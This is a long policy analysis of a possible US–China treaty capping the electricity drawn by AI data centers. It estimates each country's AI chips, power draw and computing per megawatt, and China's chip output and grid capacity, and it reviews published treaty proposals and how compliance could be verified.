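# China's electricity surplus, US grid limits and the bargaining over a power cap on AI

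## What a power cap on AI would limit

A power cap on artificial intelligence would be a treaty limit on the electricity, in megawatts, that a country's AI data centers may draw at once. It is one way the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, might slow that development by agreement. Most plans for such an agreement would limit chips or calculations. Because a power cap would limit electricity instead, its effect on a country would depend on both how many chips the country can get and how much electricity its data centers can get. No government appears to have proposed a power cap. Existing work consists of a blog post that calls for a limit, in gigawatts, on new data centers, several detailed treaty plans that use other units, and a technical literature on how one state could check another's compliance.

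### Chips, data centers and megawatts

Developers train AI models (build them from data) and then run them for users, which is called inference. Both require specialized chips that perform vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, the best-known model, costs $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. To compare different AI chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines by processing performance. A chip that calculates twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. A data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of these chips and keeps them powered, connected and cool.

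A power cap limits the rate at which AI facilities draw electricity, measured in megawatts (millions of watts). National statistics mostly report the amount used over a period, measured in megawatt-hours or terawatt-hours (millions of megawatt-hours). A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year, and one terawatt-hour a year equals a steady draw of about 114 megawatts. For AI, either figure gives a close estimate of the other because data centers draw power fairly steadily. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists a high, continuous load that differs little between day and night as one of the signs of a data center.

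From here on, AI power means the power drawn by AI chips and their servers, networking and cooling, measured for the whole facility. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts. With the other equipment included, the facility draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's rounded figure. A treaty that counted only the chips would miss roughly three-tenths of that load and require inspectors to measure inside every server.

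A power cap would barely affect AI chips until they were switched on. The research group Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were in operation, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. A limit on chip ownership would also cover the other four million.

### Three forms of cap

An equal cap gives both countries the same limit in megawatts. A freeze holds each country at the AI power it has when the treaty starts. An additions cap limits how much AI power each country may add in a year, regardless of how much it already has. The table applies all three to two invented countries, A with 30,000 megawatts of AI power and B with 6,000.

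| Form of cap | Limit | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap | 20,000 MW each | Must shed 10,000 MW | May add 14,000 MW |
| Freeze | AI power at the start | Stays at 30,000 MW | Stays at 6,000 MW |
| Additions cap | 5,000 MW of new AI power a year each | May reach 40,000 MW after two years | May reach 16,000 MW after two years |

Of the three, only the equal cap makes A switch anything off. The freeze preserves A's fivefold lead for as long as the treaty lasts. Under the additions cap, if both countries use their full allowance, the gap stays at 24,000 megawatts, but A's lead shrinks from five times to two and a half times in two years, and to less than one and a half times in ten.

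All this assumes that B has enough chips and electricity to fill its allowance, which a treaty does not supply. A country's uncapped AI power is the amount it would run at a given date without a treaty. It equals the smaller of what the country's chips could draw and what its data centers could obtain. A cap binds when it is below uncapped AI power, so whether it binds depends on the date as well as the size of the cap. Suppose that without a treaty B would run 15,000 megawatts in 2028 and 25,000 in 2030. An equal cap of 20,000 megawatts would not limit B in 2028 but would cut its AI power by 5,000 megawatts in 2030.

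### Published proposals

The proposal closest to a power cap comes from Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, who published *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* on his blog Continuations in August 2026, ahead of a visit by Xi Jinping to the United States. Wenger wants the two governments to negotiate an additions cap, a limit on how many gigawatts of additional data centers can be built. He doesn't specify the number of gigawatts, the period, or how to divide the allowance between the two countries. He expects the next step in the race to be AI systems that improve their own successors, and he assumes these depend heavily on massive new capacity. If so, even a coarse limit would delay them significantly. He adds that the United States would gain time to fix its energy policy, including permitting.

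Wenger borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for verification. States would declare data centers of a gigawatt or more, an accounting system would track processors and memory chips, and inspectors would visit the sites. Other countries could join, and might be allowed to build more to serve their own populations. The gigawatt threshold looks easy to evade, because a country could build ten 900-megawatt sites, 9 gigawatts in all, without having to declare any of them. Detecting those sites would depend on the chip accounting.

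*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a far more detailed plan, a draft treaty that limits AI training by the amount of computation used. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would use power monitoring as one of several ways to locate existing chips, along with supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers.

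A power cap would slow the largest AI efforts but would not rule out any particular kind of training. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, a 10-megawatt facility with 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling on training in about three days. A country with a 1,000-megawatt cap and a million H100s could reach it in under an hour. The MIRI draft would let monitored data centers keep running today's models however much electricity that takes, which may or may not be a gap.

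MIRI's choice of unit is typical. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, including MIRI's. They sorted the policies by whether they stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bring newly made chips into monitored facilities, or find hidden capacity. Five of the eight proposals include power consumption monitoring, which is used to find hidden facilities. Several would also measure power inside monitored sites, as a clue to what the chips are doing. Only four of the eight specify thresholds, and none of the four does so in watts. They cap total training computation at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Two of them also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second. At H100 efficiency, these speeds correspond to about 10 and 100 megawatts, so a speed limit can be converted into a power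 limit, but only once the negotiators agree on which chip to assume.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published two plans in the summer of 2026, and neither sets a limit in megawatts. The first, *AI 2040*, is a year-by-year scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move them into data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text.

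The scenario's quantities are all amounts of computing. According to the figures quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's stock of computing grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 25 to 100 percent a year until 2040. By then the United States holds 35 percent of the stock, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent, compared with 80, 8 and 12 percent before the deal. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, reports worldwide ceilings on inference under different privacy rules, measured in H100-equivalents.

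The second plan, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, starts with American regulation and treats an international version as a later step. One option would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research whose results they publish. Other options would bar them from using any model less than about nine months old for AI research, or would hold the estimated risk of catastrophe below a set level each month. None of these options caps power. The plan comes closest in an aside on international deals made without preparation, under which the group thinks each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. Inspectors could confirm such a shutdown with an electricity meter.

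Forethought, a research organization, disputes the order of priorities in *AI 2040*, and its objection also bears on Wenger's plan. In the scenario, the deal holds back software but lets hardware grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought argues that if the deal then collapsed, AI systems could improve one another many times faster than if there had never been a deal, because so much computing power would already be available. It leans towards banning new computing and new chip factories first, and letting software advance slowly. That is close to a freeze, though again not one measured in megawatts. Forethought concedes two drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable language are probably safer than smaller, more efficient ones that do not, and software advances leak to covert projects more easily than hardware does.

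Wenger assumes that dangerous progress needs new data centers. If better software on existing chips can deliver much of it, a cap on additions would delay that progress less than he hopes. The cap would still leave less computing capacity available if the agreement failed.

### Why electricity, and what a megawatt buys

Electricity appeals to treaty designers because using it on a large scale leaves physical signs. A large data center needs transmission lines or its own power plant, and it must release nearly all the energy it takes in as heat. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility of about 10 megawatts has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. They cite a satellite image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. This evidence is thin, since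 it is a single analysis with only four facilities below the threshold, and it assumes that nobody tried to hide anything. But the case that a gigawatt site would be visible is strong, because it is a hundred times larger than that threshold.

Inspectors can also measure a data center's power draw at the substation without knowing whether it runs Nvidia chips, Huawei chips or something they have never seen before. A treaty that counts H100-equivalents needs an agreed conversion rate for every new chip model, and the parties would have reason to haggle over each one.

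However, a meter reading can't show whether a load is AI. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw steady loads. Any workable power cap would need declarations and inspections in addition to meters, and Wenger's plan includes both.

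The main objection to a power cap is that chips differ widely in computing per megawatt, the calculations per second they deliver for each megawatt of AI power. If country A's chips deliver twice as much per megawatt as country B's, capping both at 10,000 megawatts leaves A with twice the computing. Chips also improve. If computing per megawatt rises by a third each year, about the recent pace for the largest AI supercomputers, computing under a fixed cap could more than quadruple in five years. Negotiators could offset this by lowering the cap on a schedule, but they would have to agree on the schedule too.

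Such a treaty is hard to judge because the two countries have unequal access to electricity as well as to chips. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which also warns that grid capacity and permitting rules are tightening there. The American AI developer Anthropic wrote in 2025 that China had added over 400 gigawatts of power to its grid in the previous year, compared with several dozen in the United States, where new data centers and the plants to supply them face years of delay over permits and grid connections. Since China is short of chips and the United States is short of grid connections, it is unclear which country would be held back more by a cap set at the same number of megawatts for both.

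## AI chips in each country: their number, power draw and computing per megawatt

Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes how much power the AI chips in its country draw or how much computing they do with it. Analysts estimate both from the number of chips, the power each one needs and how fast it calculates.

### Counting the chips

Most recent estimates draw on Epoch AI's database of chip owners. Koopmanschap and Barten used it to report a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, with 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. The figures are sound, but they measure computing power in H100-equivalents, not the number of chips. They put China's share at about 5.5 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) likewise gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

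China must have many more physical chips than its count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that roughly a million Nvidia GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) reached China legally in 2024 alone. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, made about 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025. Many of the Nvidia chips were H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. Matching the processing power of one unrestricted H200 takes more than six H20s. A slow chip still needs a server, a network connection and cooling, so a count in H100-equivalents understates how much electricity China's chips use.

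The database also assigns chips to the company that owns them, so a chip that Microsoft runs in Europe counts as Microsoft's. By this count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the total in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025. A power cap requires a count by location, because electricity meters measure the power used within a country. Epoch AI released such a count in October 2026, based on customs records. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

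Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between the 5 percent and 10 percent figures for China's share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the official count raises China's share to almost 9 percent. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

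The ownership data also leave out every Chinese chip designer except Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million AI GPUs. That is about twice Huawei's estimated output for 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses a different Epoch AI dataset, which covers large computing clusters, and treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

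ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. But that total includes chips Chinese firms rent abroad, which draw no electricity in China. A reasonable range for chips inside the country at the end of 2025 is 1.4 to 3 million, and the customs-based share implies about 2 million. The same data imply about 14.5 million for the United States.

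Some published totals are far too high, probably because they count announced projects as if they were running. Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, lists 39.6 million H100-equivalents for the United States, about twice what the whole world had bought by the end of that year. It lists 23 million for the United Arab Emirates from 188,000 chips, which would make each chip equal to more than 120 H100s. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation equals about 2.5. A smaller error in the ownership database inflated the "Other" category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents until mid-April 2026, according to the changelog of Epoch AI (2026).

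### From chips to megawatts

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, or 1,275 watts with its share of the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans. Network switches and other computing equipment add 14 percent, bringing the total to about 1,450 watts. Epoch AI uses these factors to convert chip counts into power, and checked them against CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. These figures are for IT power, the draw of the computing equipment alone.

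Finally, the calculations below assume that cooling and power conversion losses add 20 percent in both countries, which brings the power needed per H100 to nearly 1,770 watts. Ten thousand H100s then need almost 18 megawatts, so Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 10 megawatts is much too low.

Newer chips each draw more power but use less for a given amount of computing. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 needs 2,080 watts of IT power and does the work of about 2.5 H100s. A country's computing per megawatt therefore depends on its mix of chips. CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025 had an estimated 781,000 H100-equivalents on 850 megawatts, which is 1,090 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, or about 1,310 with cooling.

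A cruder method gives nearly the same answer. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's power figures cover only the chips, and it estimates that a whole data center uses roughly twice as much. Doubling 10 gigawatts and dividing by 15 million gives about 1,330 watts per H100 equivalent.

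At 1,310 watts each, the 14.5 million H100-equivalents in the United States would need 19 gigawatts if all were running. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the share in operation worldwide at 80%, which would reduce the US figure to 15 gigawatts. American AI power at the end of 2025 was therefore between 15 and 19 gigawatts, with the lower figure closer to what the chips in operation needed.

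China's chips differ so much in efficiency that each type needs its own calculation. The best evidence on Huawei's chips is from a working data center in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes the site as having an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power, or 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. The other rates in this table are assumptions. The rate for the legal Nvidia chips is a wide range because nobody knows how many are H20s, and the rate for the smaller Chinese makers is a kilowatt per chip.

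| Chips in China, end of 2025 | Quantity | IT power per unit | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia | 0.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.5–3 kW | 0.6–1.2 GW |
| Huawei | 0.7 million H100-equivalents | 2.1 kW | 1.5 GW |
| Smuggled Nvidia | 0.29–1.6 million H100-equivalents | 1.3 kW | 0.4–2.1 GW |
| Other Chinese makers | 0–0.85 million chips | 1 kW | 0–0.9 GW |
| Total | | | 2.5–5.7 GW |

Cooling raises the total to between 3 and 7 gigawatts. The United States therefore had about seven times as much computing as China, used roughly four times as much power for AI, and got about 1.7 times as much computing from each megawatt. The sevenfold ratio is the most reliable because it comes directly from the customs data, while the other two depend on the table's assumptions.

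Electricity statistics provide a check on these estimates. The International Energy Agency estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, with 45 percent of it in the United States and 25 percent in China. Those shares equal average draws of about 21 and 12 gigawatts, for data centers of every kind. China's 3 to 7 gigawatts for AI chips fits under its total, though 7 would leave surprisingly little for everything else. The American estimate is a tighter fit, because AI chips alone would have needed, by the end of 2025, most of what all American data centers drew on average in 2024. Rapid growth explains part of that, since Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Chips also spend much of their time below their rated maximum, so metered consumption would be lower than these estimates. Both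 reasons favor the lower half of each range.

The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If each draws as much power as a B300, the current Blackwell model, and 72 percent go to the United States, they would add 11 to 12 gigawatts there, not counting Google's and Amazon's own chips. Huawei's expected 1.5 million chips would add about 3 gigawatts in China. By the end of 2026, chips in the United States could use 30 gigawatts or more, and those in China 6 to 10, if data centers have room for all of them.

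A shortage of chips and limited grid connections both slow the growth of American AI power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production had become a binding constraint on the pace of building.

### Computing per megawatt

Nvidia and Huawei sell AI chips in large preassembled systems. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips, and the GB300 version uses the newer B300. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. The table compares these systems at 8-bit precision, which means calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents use the same measure, and one H100-equivalent is about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second.

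| System | Chips | AI power | Computing, H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 server | 8 | 14 kW | 8 | 570 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 kW | 180 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 195 kW | 180 | 920 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | – | – | 5.4 times Blackwell, by Nvidia's claim |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 760 kW | 300 | 400 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 13,000–18,000 kW | 4,100 | 230–310 |

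Apart from Nvidia's claim, the power and efficiency figures are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates, with 20 percent added for cooling. The calculations use the same 8-bit computing speed for the B300 as for the B200.

In the GB200 NVL72 row, 72 chips at 2.5 H100-equivalents each provide 180 H100-equivalents of computing. At 2,080 watts per chip, they need 180 kilowatts including cooling.

Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 add up to an estimated 880,000 H100-equivalents. About 1.07 million of them are Ascend 950s, each worth half an H100. The other 430,000 are Ascend 910Cs, which account for the remaining 340,000 or so H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.8 each. A CloudMatrix with 384 Ascend 910Cs therefore has about 300 H100-equivalents, 1.7 times as many as the NVL72. At Horinger's ratio of computing to IT power, it needs 630 kilowatts of IT power, or 760 with cooling, which is 4.2 times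 as much as the NVL72. Nvidia's system therefore delivers 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and the connections use power too. According to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, a CloudMatrix contains 192 ordinary processors and 6,912 optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia keeps its 72 chips close enough together to connect them with copper.

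The ratio of 2.5 may be too high, because it compares a calculated power draw for Nvidia with a real site for Huawei. Comparing two real sites is fairer. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate campus Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has about 510,000 H100-equivalents on 590 megawatts of IT power. At the rate used in the table, its chips should need only about 425 megawatts, so Abilene has either spare capacity or extra equipment. Abilene has 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power and Horinger has 476, a ratio of 1.8. If Horinger has as much slack as Abilene, a CloudMatrix draws less power than the figure in the table.

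The B300's advantage also depends on numerical precision. AI developers increasingly use 4-bit numbers, which are less exact but faster to process. At 4 bits, Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 × 10^15 operations a second, against 2 × 10^15 for Huawei's Ascend 950. The B300 therefore does between four and five times as much computing per megawatt at 4 bits, compared with three to four times at 8 bits. Comparing Nvidia's 4-bit figure with Huawei's 8-bit figure makes the gap look twice as large.

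Chinese national statistics can lead to a bigger mistake. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's program to build data centers in its western provinces aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops in 2025, measured at 32 bits (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second). Dividing that target by the H100's 8-bit speed wrongly gives about 150,000 H100s. An H100 does roughly 30 times fewer ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so the target corresponds to over four million H100s.

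For some work, memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to reread the model's stored values for every few characters, so memory often limits how fast it can work. A CloudMatrix can move about 1,230 terabytes a second between its memory and its processors, and an NVL72 about 576. Per megawatt, Nvidia leads by 2 times in memory speed, compared with 2.5 times in arithmetic. The gap between those two leads is larger for the newest chips. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with fast memory, has half the B300's bandwidth, which leaves Nvidia ahead by only 1.2 to 1.6 times per megawatt. An equal power cap would therefore leave the two countries closer in serving certain AI models than in training them.

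Nvidia's chips have higher utilization, the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in real work. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that Huawei's 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, although its rated speed is 80 percent of the H100's. Adjusting for that difference would raise the 2.5 ratio to 3.3. Software causes much of the shortfall. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia when even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. This disadvantage could shrink faster than the others, because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to improve Huawei's software.

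The hardware gap will probably widen. The Ascend 950 delivers less 8-bit computing than its predecessor, the 910C. The effect is visible at Horinger, where a new hall due in early 2028 should add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts of IT power. That is 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 476 in the halls now running. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the new hall's racks will be empty; a full hall using the same power would reach about 370 per megawatt.

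Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, but the manufacturing process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent over that time. The rest of the gain has to come from using larger or more pieces of silicon in each package, which usually takes more electricity. Huawei could therefore meet its entire roadmap with little improvement in computing per megawatt.

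Nvidia claims a 5.4-fold improvement for Vera Rubin, its 2026 generation. The claim deserves some skepticism because manufacturers tend to choose the workload and precision that make a new product look best. But even a doubling would give new American data centers more than six times the computing per megawatt of new Huawei ones, so the ratio of 1.7 for everything installed by the end of 2025 is a poor guide to a cap that takes effect in 2028 or 2030.

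### How many chips China can make

American export controls limit China's production of AI chips in two ways. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. As a result, its leading manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

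For now, China's AI chip output is limited more by memory than by processors. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* estimates that the 2025 output of CXMT, China's main memory maker, was enough for about 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, while SMIC could make processors for millions. Huawei made 800,000 chips that year by using up stockpiled foreign parts. Chinese firms had bought more than ten million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks before the export ban, and TSMC had made nearly three million Ascend processor dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of export controls.

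Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips it forecasts for the year, about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, 750,000 will use a slower type of memory common in phones and laptops, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

The best-known low estimate comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. Its main scenario had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. An aggressive scenario doubled these numbers, and McGuire called its 2025 figure of 800,000 twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI has since settled on the same figure. McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei could assemble from foreign parts, but his main point, that they would be weak, has held up much better. Even in his aggressive scenario,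 Huawei's 2026 output had only about 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI now estimates slightly less.

Low manufacturing yield (the share of chips that work) could limit output even after memory becomes plentiful. Large chips are more likely to contain a flaw than small ones, which is probably why Huawei shrank the Ascend 950's two processor dies to about 400 square millimeters each, from about 665 in the 910C. But its roadmap now calls for more silicon in every package, which gives each package more ways to fail.

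The next table shows how many gigawatts of AI power each year's new chips would need under the main forecasts. These figures are calculated from the forecasts, using an assumed 400 to 800 H100-equivalents per megawatt for 2030.

| Year | Forecast of Huawei's output | H100-equivalents | New AI power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Epoch AI, median | 0.9 million | about 3 GW |
| 2027 | McGuire, main scenario | 1 million | 3–4 GW |
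| 2027 | McGuire, aggressive scenario | 2 million | 6–9 GW |
| 2028 | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | 2.5–4 GW |
| 2030 | Epoch AI, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 15–45 GW |

The 2028 estimate assumes that CXMT increases the silicon wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month. The estimate excludes smuggled memory and chips that use slower memory, so actual output should be higher. Output could reach 11 million H100-equivalents if Huawei obtained over $40 billion worth of smuggled HBM in a single year, but Epoch AI calls that implausible.

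The 2030 case is a rough calculation that generously assumes Chinese memory factories will process two million wafers a month, 30 percent of them for HBM. One participant in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* goes further, saying China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing after 2030 if it masters the most advanced lithography. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese lithography machines of that kind until after 2030.

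These forecasts count only Huawei. Other Chinese designers would compete for the same memory and add some output. Even so, the jump between 2028 and 2030 is large enough to matter for a treaty. Using only its own chips, China would add a few gigawatts a year until about 2028, and at that rate it would take a long time to reach a high cap. If its memory industry grows as fast as the optimistic case assumes, it could fill the same cap in a year or two after 2030. Chinese chips would also provide less computing under a given cap, since they need two to four times as much electricity per H100-equivalent as Nvidia's Blackwell systems.

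### Licensed sales

China could reach a power cap much sooner with American chips. Since October 2022, the United States has banned sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. It has repeatedly changed the rules for weaker chips, imposing and lifting controls on the H20 several times in 2025 alone. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory.

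Nvidia had received US licenses to sell H200s to China but had shipped none by late January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies then waited months for Beijing's permission to order, and got it only for specific institutions and applications, as Tom's Hardware reported in the spring. Beijing wants to protect its own chip industry but also to keep its AI companies competitive with foreign rivals. American licensing therefore sets only an upper limit on sales.

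That limit could be high. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 chips alone would give China more than three times the computing Huawei is likely to produce that year. They would need about 5 gigawatts of power, and the 2027 chips would need about 8.

The H200 is also more efficient than anything Huawei sells, providing about 570 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 400 for a CloudMatrix. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that warned against selling the chips to China, estimated that H200s would let Chinese labs build training supercomputers as capable as American ones for 50 percent more money. But that estimate compared the H200 with Blackwell, and the H200 will be even further behind Vera Rubin.

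Sales on that scale would more than double China's AI power in two years. An equal cap of 15 gigawatts could then constrain China by the end of 2027, whereas Huawei's output alone might not reach that level before 2029.

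## How much electricity China could give to AI

Until about 2028, the AI chips China makes itself will probably add only a few gigawatts of power demand a year, which its grid can easily supply. The grid's limits would matter for a power cap set later, or for one that followed large American chip sales to China. Those limits depend less on the grid's size than on how much of it is idle when demand peaks.

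### Capacity and plans

China generated about 10,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *“十五五”时期我国能源发展展望* (2026), by the Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research at the Beijing Institute of Technology. That is an average of 1,210 gigawatts. China consumed 10,400 terawatt-hours, more than double the American total, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). Its AI chips needed 3 to 7 gigawatts at the end of 2025, well under 1 percent of the country's electricity demand.

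The figures for China's building boom are much larger because they measure nameplate capacity, the most a power plant can produce. China's total capacity was 3,890 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to National Energy Administration data in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026).

The administration also reported, on January 28, 2026, that China had added 543 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, though the number circulates with different dates. Total capacity at the end of the year was 16.1 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies an increase of about 540 gigawatts. The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) lists 315 gigawatts of solar and 119 of wind, and Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026) gives about 93 of coal and gas. The figure of over 400 gigawatts that Anthropic cited in 2025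 was for 2024.

Solar construction has since slowed. China installed about 124 gigawatts of solar in the first ten months of 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026) reports that total capacity from all sources reached 4,160 gigawatts by the end of October, up 10.9 percent from a year earlier. Total capacity grew by about 140 gigawatts in the last two months of 2025. A similar increase this year would bring it to 4,300 gigawatts, the year-end figure that the China Electricity Council, an industry association, forecast in July.

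The government expects China to have 5,400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2030, including more than 2,800 of wind and solar, according to the state news site 中国网's *《新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划》发布 将实施一批重大战略工程* (2026). That would mean adding 300 gigawatts a year, little more than half the 2025 pace. The research firm BloombergNEF projects that China will add 3,400 gigawatts in five years, more than twice as much, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Official targets have been much too low before. China reached its 2030 goal of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar six years early, according to Carbon Brief's *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change?* (2026).

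### Moving power east and data west

Much of China's new capacity is in the west and north, far from the coastal cities and factories that use the most electricity. Ultra-high-voltage lines carry the power to them. Doubling a line's voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts the energy lost as heat to a quarter. China has more than 50,000 kilometers of these lines in 44 corridors, according to iChongqing's *China’s Monthly Power Use Matches Japan’s Annual Consumption* (2025). One 800-kilovolt line runs from Hami, in the far western region of Xinjiang, to Chongqing.

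In 2025 China's grid moved 998 terawatt-hours between regions and 2,124 terawatt-hours between provinces, according to *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026). The flow between regions was nearly a tenth of national consumption and averaged 114 gigawatts. Five provinces, led by Inner Mongolia, each exported over 100 terawatt-hours more than they imported. Shanghai got nearly half its electricity from outside the city, according to *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2026).

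China wants to raise its west-to-east transmission capacity from 340 to more than 420 gigawatts by 2030, with 15 new ultra-high-voltage lines, according to *Çin'in 2030'a kadar yaklaşık 3 trilyon dolarlık enerji yatırımı elektriğe odaklanıyor* (Kabakcı, 2026). Trade between provinces also has to improve. The government plans to "basically" establish a unified national electricity market by 2030, according to *China targets clean, low-carbon new energy system by 2030* (Xinhua, 2026), so evidently there isn't one yet. Until there is, a surplus in Inner Mongolia may not reach a data center in Zhejiang even when the transmission lines have spare capacity.

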